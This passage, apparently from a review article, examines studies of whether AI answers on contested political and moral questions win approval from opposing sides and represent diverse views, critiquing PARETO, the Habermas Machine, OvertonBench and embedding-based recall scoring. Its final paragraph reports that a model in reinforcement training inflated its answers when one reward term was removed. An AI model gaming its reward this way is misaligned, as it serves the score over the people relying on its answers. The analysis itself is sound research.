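| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |

On average, Grok's default answer and the balanced answer both have a gap of 0.01, but the balanced answer scores 0.08 higher with both sides, so the selection eliminates Grok's. Claude's answer eliminates Llama's because it scores higher with conservatives and equally well with liberals. The balanced answer eliminates Gemini's in the same way. Of the five remaining answers, the balanced answer has the smallest gap, and Claude's has the next smallest, 0.06.

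Stray and colleagues made the selection separately for each of the 20 issues, and the balanced answer was selected on 12. On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers reached 0.70 with both sides on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. Abortion and healthcare were among the hardest issues.

Grok's answers lean towards liberals on some issues, such as abortion, and towards conservatives on others, such as deportation, so these leans cancel out in its averages. The paper also reports the average of the lower of the two scores on each issue, which is 0.56 for Grok and 0.67 for the balanced answer. We can use this to calculate the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, because the gap on any issue equals the sum of the two scores minus twice the lower one. Grok's gap averages 0.60 + 0.61 − 2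 × 0.56 = 0.09, and the balanced answer's averages 0.68 + 0.69 − 2 × 0.67 = 0.03. Rounding could shift either result by up to 0.02.

The other four default answers scored higher with liberals on average, and GPT's had the widest gap (0.12). This lean probably comes from what the answers contained rather than from conservatives judging AI more harshly, because the two sides rated one-sided arguments in almost the same way. Conservatives gave 0.74 to the argument for their own side and 0.47 to the argument against it, and liberals gave 0.75 and 0.48. The lean also varied by issue, and most of the default answers scored higher with conservatives on school vouchers and hate speech.

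The cleanest comparison is between GPT's default and balanced answers, since the same model wrote both and neither argued for a side. Conservatives' approval was higher for the balanced answer (0.68, up from 0.60), while liberals' was slightly lower (0.69, down from 0.72). GPT had two prepared arguments to draw on when it wrote the balanced answer, so some of the gain may come from the extra drafting. Only GPT wrote balanced answers, so the study doesn't show whether Claude or Grok would have done as well with the same instructions.

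### What people lose when the other side gets a paragraph

On average, each side scored the balanced answer 0.06 lower than the argument written for that side. This small gap suggests that partisans may not abandon a balanced model for one that agrees with them. Liberals gave their highest score to the liberal argument on 14 of the 20 issues, and to a default answer or the balanced one on the other six.

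The loss was far larger on a few issues. Liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services, and conservatives' fell by 26% on abortion. If the second figure means 0.26 on the scale from 0 to 1, it is a full step, such as from "agree" to the midpoint. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people disapproving of the other side's presence in the answer at all. That may be right, but the balanced answer also shortened the conservative case to one brief paragraph and ended by weighing trade-offs. Someone who believes that abortion is killing could object to any of these changes. Showing conservatives the same brief paragraph on its own would help separate the explanations.

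People found an argument for their own side at least as fair as the balanced answer, even though the argument stated its claims as facts and left out the opposing case. On average, their agreement with "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower for the balanced answer. People's fairness ratings are therefore poor evidence that an answer treats their opponents fairly, which supports the decision to ask both sides.

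Charged prompts lowered approval, especially of the default answers. The researchers estimated this with a regression that separates the effect of the prompt's tone from the effects of the issue, the answer type, and the reader's side and demographics. They conclude that charged prompts are harder for models to answer well. But the participants hadn't written these prompts. A supporter of affirmative action who read the question about racism may have been annoyed by the question itself and marked the answer down as a result. People who ask such questions themselves might react differently.

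Participants also explained in their own words what they liked or disliked, and the researchers used a language model to label their reasons. People who liked a balanced answer praised its even-handedness more often than people who liked a default answer (66% against 29%), but praised its clarity less often (72% against 82%). People who disliked a balanced answer were more likely than those who disliked a default answer to find it unclear (20% against 10%) and to complain of false balance (10% against 6%). One participant wrote that the voucher question didn't have two sides because the other side was wrong.

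### What does a score of 0.60 mean?

A score of 0.60 corresponds to an average rating of 3.4 on the 5-point scale, a little above "neither agree nor disagree". With that average, the share of people who approve could be anywhere from 20% (if all of them strongly agree and everyone else picks the midpoint) to 80% (if all of them agree and everyone else strongly disagrees), so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60% approve. The balanced answer's 0.68 corresponds to an average of about 3.7, still short of "agree".

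Stray and colleagues nevertheless write of "high rates of approval" on both sides. An earlier proposal of the same rule, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, did score answers by a rate, the percentage of people on each side who say that an answer fairly represents their view. PARETO contains the individual ratings, so anyone can calculate such percentages from it.

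In analyzing participants' comments, the researchers averaged each person's ratings on all seven statements and counted an answer as liked if the average was at least 0.75 and disliked if it was 0.25 or less. By this rough measure, people liked 42% of the balanced answers they read and disliked 4%, compared with 37% and 7% for default answers and 34% and 14% for one-sided arguments. More than half of the reactions to balanced answers fell in between. These figures probably understate approval, because two of the seven statements were about trusting the AI and using it again, and people agreed with those less. Still, balanced answers seem to have succeeded at least as much because few people disliked them as because many liked them.

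### How certain are the winners?

The 1,600 texts received 29,736 readings, or about 19 each, with nine or ten from each side if the sides were equal. That is too few to judge a single text. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.28, slightly more than one step on the scale, one side's average for one text has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.18.

The scores for each issue pool the answers to all ten prompts. When the balanced format wins on gun control, its ten answers scored best as a group. Gun owners may have disliked one of them without much effect on the result. The study therefore supports advice about how to write answers, but it can't show that people on both sides approve of a particular answer.

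Pooling gives each type of answer about 186 readers per issue, or 93 per side. Under the same assumption, the margin of error is about 0.06 for one side's score and 0.08 for the gap between the sides. It is wider if the sides are unequal. If only a fifth of the participants took one side of an issue, that side's score would come from about 37 readers and have a margin of about 0.09.

Many of the differences that decide a winner are smaller than this. If both sides liked an answer equally, its measured gap would still exceed 0.05 more than one time in five. An answer with a true gap of 0.08 would have a measured gap below 0.03 about one time in nine. If the true gap were zero on every issue, chance would still produce an average gap of about 0.03, which matches the balanced answer's average gap.

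Chance may therefore explain some of the balanced answer's defeats. It lost on eight issues but missed the frontier on only three, so on at least five it was on the frontier and lost to an answer with a smaller measured gap. Chance may also explain some of its wins. It won on 12 issues and no other type won on more than three, which is good evidence that the format works well in general, but the specific issues it won on would probably change if other people took the survey.

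The averages over all 20 issues are much more precise, with a margin of about 0.013 for each side. The balanced answer scores 0.04 higher than Claude's default among conservatives, which is well beyond chance, and 0.01 lower among liberals, which could be due to chance. Liberals do seem to approve of GPT's default slightly more than the balanced answer.

The claim that some answer scores above 0.60 with both sides on every issue may also be overstated, because the same ratings were used to pick the best of the eight types and to score it. The top score is usually partly due to chance, so it tends to be too high. On issues where the best answer only just passed 0.60, its true score may be below 0.60. A simple fix would be to pick the best type using half of the participants and score it using the other half.

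Stray and colleagues' results changed little in other robustness tests. The balanced answer still had 12 wins when they used the ratio or the minimum in place of the gap, and the only change was that Claude gained one win and Gemini lost one under the minimum. The overall pattern also held when they replaced approval with each of the other statements, including those about trust and future use. In the regression, age, sex, ethnicity and employment made little difference to approval. The main result is therefore unlikely to depend on one formula or one survey statement, but these tests don't show how often the winner on an issue would change with a new sample of readers.

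### Writing for people whose views are known

The models in PARETO wrote for people whose opinions they had not been given. In earlier experiments, a model first received the opinions of a small group and then wrote a statement for that group to endorse.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, worked with groups of four or five people in the UK. Each person wrote a short opinion on a policy question, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how much each person would agree with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the highest predicted average agreement. The group then rated the chosen statements on a 7-point scale.

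Participants started out on different sides in about half of the rounds, and in 40.8% of those, everyone in the group at least somewhat agreed with a statement from the model. This is a less demanding test than PARETO's, because a single dissenter was enough for a round to count as divided. Participants also preferred the model's best statement to the best opinion from another member 65% of the time, but the other members were explaining their own views and weren't trying to get others to agree.

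The experiment also offers some evidence that knowing the readers' views helps. The researchers sometimes left one or two people's opinions out of what they gave the model, without telling anyone. The excluded people agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less on the 7-point scale than the others did, though they rated the quality about the same. So good writing alone doesn't explain why people agreed. The researchers also tried choosing drafts by the minimum or the product of the predicted scores, and found no reliable difference in either the average rating or the lowest one.

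Several of the same researchers later built the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 people in total. The machine adds a second round, in which group members criticise the first statement and the machine revises it. Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether this was just because they had put effort into the criticism, the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the new statements ignored it. Participants ranked the statements that used their criticism higher than those that ignored it.

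The researchers also compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as the mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Neither the machine's statement nor the mediator's went through a round of criticism. The other five members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but their lead in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', but no more likely to include the minority's view.

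The 56% counts individual choices, most of which could have come from a satisfied majority in each group, so it is weak evidence that people on opposite sides both approved. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave the minority more than its share. Anyone aiming for equal approval from both sides might welcome this, but it is a bias under a proportional standard.

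Some of the approval may also have come from trust in the machine itself. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises an objection by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg that participants may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood its design and thought it was objective. Participants in the standard procedure knew that an algorithm had written the statements. PARETO participants also knew that they were rating an AI, but this was true for all eight types of answer, so it can't easily explain why one type did better than another.

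People's opinions also moved during the deliberations with the Habermas Machine, and groups ended up less divided than they began. This didn't happen when participants only read each other's opinions. Tessler and colleagues found similar shifts in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population. High endorsement at the end of such a process may partly reflect changed minds. In PARETO, people stated their position before they read the answer, so the answer couldn't affect which side they were on.

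The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in the project by Konya and colleagues faced a much deeper conflict than most of these groups. The organisers treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third side, and first held a separate dialogue with each side. About 120 people then wrote and voted on statements together. The organisers used GPT-4 to condense the statements that had support on all sides, and experts checked the wording. Everyone then voted again on the finished texts. The published figures come from this second vote, not the one that selected the ideas, which avoids part of the problem with PARETO's winners.

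The figures are approval rates, meaning the share of people who chose "agree" or "strongly agree", so they can't be compared with the 0.68 in PARETO, which is an average rating. All five joint demands to world leaders received at least 90% approval on every side, and the five messages to residents of the region received at least 84%. The organisers published only some of the results.

Konya and colleagues warn that people on opposite sides agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on specific ones, so a method that rewards agreement may favour bland statements. Their own results fit this only in part. The lowest figure, 84%, was for a specific demand to end the occupation and settlement expansion, while 96% on every side supported the more general right of both peoples to self-determination. But the top-ranked demand to world leaders, for an immediate ceasefire and the release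 of all hostages, was also specific, and at least 92% on every side agreed with it.

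## How much of the range of views do people find in model answers?

A high endorsement score doesn't show how many views an answer contains. To measure this, Poole-Dayan and colleagues built OvertonBench, which uses human ratings to count how many of the groups that disagree about a question feel represented by a model's answer. The eight models they tested scored between 0.35 and 0.42, where 1 means that every group felt represented on every question. A group counts as represented only if its members rate the answer highly on average, and people can give a low rating to an answer that states their view. The scores therefore don't show that the answers left out about 60% of the views.

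### What the participants did

The researchers recruited 1,208 people through Prolific, with a mix of ages, genders, ethnic groups and party affiliations that matched the US population. Each person received three questions at random from a pool of 60. For each question, participants went through three steps:

1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read the eight models' answers in random order and rated each one for felt representation, from 1 to 5.
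3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "neutral".

OvertonBench collected 28,992 ratings, about 60 per answer, compared with about 19 per text in PARETO. But OvertonBench's scores depend on the average rating within each opinion cluster, and some clusters are very small.

The first participants had no earlier statements to vote on, so the researchers supplied ten from a 100-person pilot study for the political questions. For the other questions, a GPT model wrote eight statements, each modelled on a different pilot participant's values and style. The opinion clusters came only from participants' votes on statements, not from their ratings of the models' answers, so a cluster can't look well represented just because the algorithm grouped satisfied people together.

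Fifteen of the questions come from the study of slant by Westwood and colleagues and concern political issues such as gun control, tariffs and mass deportation. That study had 30 questions, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues used their pilot to drop questions if nearly everyone agreed, most people took a neutral position, or few people thought the issue important. The other 45 questions come from PRISM, a dataset of questions written by people around the world, and cover subjects such as religion, family and work. They include "Do you believe in God?" and "Is piracy theft?"

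The researchers chose the PRISM questions by reading them, without a pilot study, and some are not contested in the way gun control is. One asks how to tactfully approach a friend who is late repaying £100. People may prefer different advice, but few would expect a good answer to set out every approach.

### Turning ratings into coverage

A cluster counts as covered if its average rating of an answer is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). If a question has K clusters, the coverage of the answer is

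C = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) / K,

where c₁ is 1 if the answer covers the first cluster and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for the others. A model's overall score, which the researchers call its OvertonScore, is its average coverage across the questions.

This formula gives every cluster the same weight, however few people belong to it. That fits the idea of an Overton window, where a view is either in or out, but it makes a rare view as costly to omit as a common one. The researchers therefore also report weighted coverage:

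C_w = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_Kc_K,

where w₁ is the share of participants who belong to the first cluster.

The gun control question had six clusters. An answer that covered only the supporters of stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and the people with a mixed position (about 5%) would have coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, and weighted coverage of 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66. An answer that covered only the other four clusters would have coverage of 0.67 and weighted coverage of about 0.34, so the two answers would rank in opposite orders on the two measures.

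Poole-Dayan and colleagues give a starker example on their conference poster, about whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions. Participants fell into three clusters, with 49 people who wanted strict rules, three who wanted to balance regulation against its economic impact, and eight who opposed regulation. OpenAI's o4-mini covered only the first cluster, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick covered only the second. Each has coverage of 0.33, but o4-mini's weighted coverage is 49/60, or 0.82, and Maverick's is 3/60, or 0.05.

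The poster simplifies slightly by leaving out the fourth cluster that the paper lists for this question. The paper's weights imply that this cluster had just one member. Including that person's view in the reference set lowers coverage from 0.33 to 0.25 for both models but barely changes o4-mini's weighted coverage (0.80).

### A majority or an average?

The paper defines an answer as covering a view if a majority of the people who hold that view feel represented. Its calculation instead requires the cluster's average rating to reach 4.

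Suppose the five members of a cluster rate an answer 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. Four of them feel mostly represented and the fifth chose the midpoint, but the average is 3.8, so the cluster doesn't count as covered. If the ratings were 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2, only three people would feel at least mostly represented, yet the cluster would count because the average would be exactly 4.

If "feeling represented" means giving a rating of 4 or 5, requiring an average of 4 is almost always stricter than the paper's own definition. It takes one 5 to offset a 3, two to offset a 2, and three to offset a 1, so a cluster can average 4 only if at least half of its members give a 4 or 5. Any cluster that reaches the average therefore also meets the definition, unless exactly half of its members give a 4 or 5. Some clusters that meet the definition still average below 4, so the published scores are probably lower than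 they would be under the definition. Calculating the difference would require the individual ratings.

The actual results for gun control show how strict the measure is. o4-mini scored 0.33 for coverage and 0.66 for weighted coverage, which matches the example with two covered clusters. The other seven models scored zero. It seems unlikely that all seven answers failed to mention the case for stricter laws, which most participants favoured. More likely, many of these participants found their view in the answer but gave a 3 because the answer also included other views or qualifications.

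*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* raises a similar objection to the automated version of the benchmark, in which a model predicts the ratings. If the test is whether the whole answer represents one person's view, an answer that takes that person's side often scores higher than one that presents several views. The paper proposes asking instead whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's opinion. This is closer to the definition of an Overton answer, but it measures whether a view is present, and someone can find their view in an answer without feeling well represented by it.

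The results from PARETO also suggest that a cut-off of 4 is hard to reach. Its participants rated even arguments for their own side only about 4 on average, and they rated the balanced answer below 4. PARETO measured approval rather than felt representation, and its questions and participants were different. But if ratings of felt representation follow the same pattern, many groups would miss the cut-off even for an answer that presented their case well.

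### What the models scored

The table gives the adjusted scores for all 60 questions, then splits the unweighted scores by question set.

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | 15 political questions | 45 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
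| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The average score is 0.39 unweighted and 0.48 weighted. The published abstract gives the range of unweighted scores as 0.35 to 0.41, although DeepSeek V3's score of 0.417 rounds to 0.42.

The adjusted scores come from a regression that accounts for some questions being harder than others. They also seem to count every cluster once, which gives a question with 19 clusters more influence than one with three. On the political questions, DeepSeek R1 covered 47 of the 144 clusters and DeepSeek V3 covered 34. The difference is 9% of the clusters, which matches the gap between their adjusted scores (0.31 and 0.22). The gap is only 0.04 if we calculate coverage for each question and then take the average, as in the formula.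 Without the adjustment, the scores for all 60 questions run from 0.35 to 0.43, with DeepSeek V3 still first and Gemma 3 still last.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compare the models with a hypothetical one that covers exactly one view on each question, which would score 0.169. The real models score more than twice that, so on a typical question they satisfy several clusters.

The researchers also pooled the models, counting a cluster as covered if its members gave at least one of the eight answers an average rating of 4 or more. This raises coverage to 0.69 and weighted coverage to 0.77. They conclude that a substantial part of the Overton window would remain uncovered even if someone combined the most representative answers. But nobody rated a combined answer, and a person who gives 5 to an answer that argues for her position might give 3 to a longer one that makes the same argument alongside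 seven others. Pooling also makes very small clusters easy to cover, since a cluster of one counts as covered if that person gave any of the eight answers a 4 or 5.

No one knows whether a score near 1 is achievable. The perfectly pluralistic model on the poster is hypothetical. Researchers could write an answer that includes every cluster's view and ask the same kinds of people to rate it. We would then know how much of the gap below 1 comes from missing views and how much from how strict the scale is.

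### Why do most models miss the weighted baseline?

The weighted scores have a different baseline. A model that covered only the largest cluster on every question would score 0.524. DeepSeek V3 scores just above this, at 0.530, and the other seven models score below 0.524.

This looks worse for the models than it is, because covering even the largest cluster consistently is harder than it sounds. The imaginary model does so on all 60 questions, always getting an average of at least 4 from that group. On gun control, seven of the eight real models failed to reach that average.

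Poole-Dayan and colleagues attribute the pattern to models that often covered the perspectives of smaller groups but sometimes missed the majority's. They point to Gemma 3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose weighted scores on the political questions were lower than their unweighted ones. For example, on a question about Russia, one of the eight clusters contained roughly 80% of the participants. Each of these three models covered four clusters that together contained only about 7% of the participants. Llama 4 Maverick also covered four, including the largest, and got a weighted score of 0.86.

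The explanation matches the numbers, but the three models weren't necessarily better at expressing minority views, because small clusters can reach the average of 4 needed to count as covered by luck. Suppose each person in every cluster has a 20% chance of rating an answer 5, a 35% chance of rating it 4, 20% for 3, 15% for 2 and 10% for 1. The expected average is then 3.4 in every cluster. A cluster of one person would still count as covered 55% of the time, which is the chance of a single 4 or 5, while a cluster of 40 people would count about one time in a thousand. The answer would seem to represent minorities and neglect the majority, even though both groups felt the same about it.

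Across all questions, the researchers found that larger clusters gave slightly higher average ratings (a correlation of 0.25). They regard this as evidence that the unweighted score isn't biased towards majority views. It also suggests that models aren't generally worse at representing big groups. The more likely problem is that a big group's average is often a little below 4, so the weighted score loses that group's entire weight.

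### The best model depends on the questions

On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest score and DeepSeek V3 the lowest. On the other 45 questions, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last, ahead of Gemma 3. In the weighted scores, o4-mini also led on politics, with 0.54 to DeepSeek V3's 0.27, but it came last on the other questions, with 0.47 to DeepSeek V3's 0.62.

DeepSeek V3's first place overall mostly reflects the non-political questions, which make up 45 of the 60. If the political and non-political sets counted equally, o4-mini would come first with about 0.38 and DeepSeek V3 would be in the middle with about 0.36. The 45–15 split was a practical choice, and nobody has argued that it matches what users ask.

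Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that Overton pluralism is not a single general ability. This seems right, though 15 questions are few. o4-mini's lead in coverage did not hold on every question. It ranked first outright on five (defunding the police, gay conversion, the death penalty, healthcare and gun control), tied for first on three, and trailed at least one other model on the remaining seven.

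In an earlier workshop paper on the study, with 100 participants and 30 political questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that o4-mini came first. They grouped people by which of three prepared positions each person chose, and had not yet introduced the votes. The result suggests that o4-mini's lead on political questions doesn't depend entirely on the clustering, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the 15 questions in the final study come from the same 30.

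All the models did worse on political questions, averaging 0.28 compared with 0.43 on the others. The researchers attribute this to the political questions having more clusters (9.6 on average, compared with 7.1). That can only be a small part of the reason, because they also found that the number of clusters on a question correlated only weakly with coverage (−0.17 on average). The choice of questions may matter more. The pilot removed political questions on which most people agreed, while the PRISM set includes "Is it important to be an honest person?" A single sensible answer to that question might satisfy several clusters.

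### How much of the ranking is noise?

Most of the differences between models are too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers tested each model against the average of all eight. On the main unweighted score, only Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average (p = 0.016). On the weighted score, DeepSeek V3 was significantly above average and Gemma 3 significantly below, both with p-values of about 0.04. Even these results are uncertain, because if all eight models were equally good, eight independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false positive about a third of the time.

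The evidence for the reversal is stronger. A common correction for running eight tests requires a p-value below about 0.006. DeepSeek V3's lead on the 45 other questions meets this threshold with either score. On the political questions, o4-mini's lead meets it with the weighted score (p = 0.0001) but not with the unweighted one (p = 0.04). So each model probably did better than average on one set of questions. Their poor results on the other set are less certain, since none of those p-values meets the threshold.

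Poole-Dayan and colleagues give some comparisons too much weight, including one between Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. Meta said that Llama 4 leaned politically half as often as Llama 3.3, yet Llama 3.3 had higher coverage on both question sets. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt that efforts to reduce political bias improved representation. But the unweighted scores differ by only 0.03 on politics and less than 0.01 on the other questions, and neither model differed significantly from the average on any of the scores.

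The models date from late 2024 and the first half of 2025. Their makers have since replaced them, so the ranking is mainly useful as a record of how the method behaves.

### Moving the cut-off

The cut-off of 4 is a convention. To check its influence, the researchers recalculated everything with cut-offs of 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 and 3.9, and compared each new ranking of the models with the original. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every pair of models stays in the same order and −1 if every pair switches.

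| Questions | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 15 political | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 45 other | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Each figure is the median for the four alternative cut-offs. Eight models make 28 pairs, so a correlation of 0.64 means that about 23 pairs kept their order and five switched. Poole-Dayan and colleagues call the ranking "highly robust", which is fair for the separate question sets, where only one to three pairs typically switched. The description is generous for all 60 questions together, although the same three models stayed at the top throughout. The switches are unsurprising, since six of the eight unweighted scores lie between 0.38 and 0.40.

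The test measures only whether the ranking of the models changes with the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off can never reduce coverage, and it could raise every model's score a lot without changing the ranking. The stable ranking therefore doesn't support the claim that models cover only about 39% of the views, because that figure depends directly on the cut-off. The test also doesn't show what would happen under a stricter rule, since all the alternative cut-offs were below 4.

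*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies an adapted version of the measure, with a lower cut-off of 3.75, to statements that a model writes to bridge opposing views on proposed laws. It describes a rating of 3.75 or more as "mostly" to "fully" represented, much as Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe a 4. The invented cluster with ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3 would count as covered in that study but not in OvertonBench.

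The same paper warns that longer texts could get higher coverage because they have room to address more groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* adds that a system can look more pluralistic just by producing more views, including ones nobody supports. OvertonBench doesn't directly penalize long answers or extra views, though its raters might mark down an answer that includes their view only as one item in a long list. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effects of length and hedging on ratings to future work, so some of the differences between the models they tested could be due to answer length.

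## Can coverage be measured from the text alone?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues needed ratings from 1,208 people to score eight models on 60 questions. Text matching is much cheaper. Researchers write down a reference set of views, compare each one with the answer, and count the matches. The resulting coverage score, also called recall, can show what an answer contains, but it depends heavily on the method of comparison. It also doesn't show whether people who hold a view would recognise the answer's version of it as their own.

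The simplest reference set has two entries, "yes" and "no". Lake and colleagues in effect used such a set when they had GPT-4 sort answers to controversial questions, so an answer that gave both sides had a recall of 2/2. This scoring favours balanced answers even to questions that don't call for balance, such as one in their study about whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. It also favours long answers. The chat version of Llama 2 gave both sides more often than the base version, and its answers were about eleven times as long.

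Lake and colleagues also compared the wording of answers by dividing the number of words two texts share by the total number of distinct words in the two. "The government should ban handguns" and "The government should not ban handguns" share five of six words, so their similarity is 0.83 even though they express opposite opinions. Researchers need a method that compares meanings to identify the views in an answer.

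### Three ways to compare meanings

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates how likely it is that the first implies the second. A researcher can supply the answer as the first text and a reference view as the second, and count the view as present if the probability passes a cut-off. The typical error is to miss a view that the answer reports but doesn't assert. An Overton answer consists mostly of sentences that report views, such as "Some people believe that owning a gun is a right." This doesn't strictly imply that owning a gun is a right, so a strict model may reject the match.

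A sentence embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The usual measure of closeness, cosine similarity, is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge. A view and a sentence match if their similarity passes a cut-off. This method is fast, but it tends to match texts that share a topic but not an opinion. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* reports that words repeated from the question, along with common moral and legal phrases, raised the similarity of sentences that made different points.

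The third method is to ask a language model whether the answer contains the view. The model can follow instructions to accept paraphrases and reported opinions and to reject distortions. Its typical error is to accept an opinion that is close to the reference view but not the same.

### One answer, four scores

Suppose that the reference set for gun control contains five views:

- Stricter gun laws would save lives.
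- Background checks are acceptable, but bans on particular weapons are not.
- Gun ownership is a right that the government may not restrict to improve safety.
- States and cities should set their own gun laws.
- The police should enforce existing laws before politicians pass new ones.

Here is an invented answer:

> Some people want stricter gun laws because they expect them to save lives. Others accept background checks but oppose bans on particular weapons. What suits a big city may not suit a farming county. Some gun owners object to every new law because they don't care who gets hurt.

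The answer states the cases for stricter laws and for checks without bans. It refers to local control only indirectly and leaves out who should decide. It misrepresents the argument from rights as indifference to victims, and it omits the view about enforcement. Suppose the embedding similarity to the answer's sentences is above 0.85 for the two stated views, 0.72 for the rights view, 0.58 for local control and 0.40 for enforcement.

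| Matching rule | Stricter laws | Checks, no bans | Rights | Local control | Enforcement | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, clear and accurate statements only | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 0.4 |
| Judge, hints accepted | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Embeddings, cut-off 0.70 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.6 |
| Embeddings, cut-off 0.55 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.8 |

The answer's recall doubles from the top row to the bottom row. Two of the rules give a recall of 0.6, but one counts the remark about farming counties and the other counts the caricature of gun owners.

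Recall is also unaffected by statements in the answer that match no view. If the model added that many gun owners want to sell rifles to children, recall would stay the same under all four rules, unless the matcher mistook the new sentence for one of the missing views. Researchers can catch this by also measuring precision, the share of the answer's statements that match a view in the reference set. Under the strict judge, two of the original four statements match, so precision is 0.5. Adding the invented view lowers it to two out of five, or 0.4.

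However, precision depends on the quality of the matcher. With embeddings and a cut-off of 0.55, all four original statements match, so precision is 1 despite the caricature. To catch distortions, researchers need a separate check of whether each statement describes its view fairly. Low precision also doesn't prove that the answer contains invented views, because it may contain a real view that the list lacks. As *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes, a benchmark can measure coverage only relative to the views that its collection process captures.

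### Checking for values on a fixed list

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) tested a system for writing Overton answers. In this system, six small models, trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media, each comment on a situation, and a larger model combines the comments into one answer. An entailment model then checked the answer against Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values at stake in various situations. Recall was the share of the listed values that the entailment model found in the answer.

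In relative terms, the system beat its strongest rival by 27.8% with Llama 2 13B as the larger model and by 50.3% with ChatGPT, but its recall was only 0.15 with Llama and 0.29 with ChatGPT. When the researchers added small models trained on texts about different cultures, recall rose to 0.25 and 0.38. We can't tell from such figures how many values the answers left out and how many the entailment model failed to recognise.

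The same value can also support opposing views. Supporters of a handgun ban can appeal to safety because guns kill people, and opponents can appeal to it because guns protect their owners. A check for values alone would count safety as covered even if the answer gave only one of these arguments.

Feng and colleagues also had five people and, separately, GPT-4 compare pairs of answers and choose the one that better reflected diverse values. Their system won most often with both, which supports the entailment result for the system as a whole. But the people compared complete answers, so their choices don't show whether the individual matches were right. They also agreed with each other only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

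*VITAL* (Shetty and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to health. Its dataset has 1,649 situations for testing Overton answers, with about seven options each, so one missed match lowers recall on a situation by about 0.14. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) used the dataset with the same entailment model as Feng and colleagues and reported 95% confidence intervals. Such intervals can show how much a score might vary with a different sample of situations, but not whether the matcher consistently misses certain kinds of phrasing.

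### A matcher built for training

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* uses embeddings so that the score can be calculated thousands of times during training. The reference views come from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations with machine-written perspectives that people have reviewed. Removing repetitions and filling gaps produced a set of 30,781 situations with at least five perspectives each.

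The researchers' procedure matches each sentence in the answer to at most one reference view. It pairs the most similar sentence and view, removes both from consideration, and repeats until no remaining pair reaches a similarity of 0.70. If each sentence were simply linked to its most similar view, two sentences that make different points could be matched to the same view while another view stayed unmatched. One-to-one matching prevents this, but a sentence expressing two views can count for only one of them. The procedure also masks frequent words from the question.

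To test the matcher, people paraphrased reference views, and the matcher had to link every paraphrase on a question to its source. The final version got all the links right in 94.4% of cases. The same embedding model scored 72.8% without the one-to-one rule or the training for this task. The best of four language model judges scored 81.6% and took about 16 times as long as the final matcher. All four judges had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the largest models would do.

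The 94.4% figure probably overstates how well the matcher works on real answers. It is the best result from a search over 112 combinations of settings, and the paraphrases were faithful by design. The test contained no hints or caricatures like those in the gun control example.

During training, a model earned up to 1.5 points for recall, 0.3 for keeping its perspectives distinct and 0.2 for correct formatting. Without the points for distinctness, the model inflated its answers. The score does not penalise an invented view that differs from the others in the answer.

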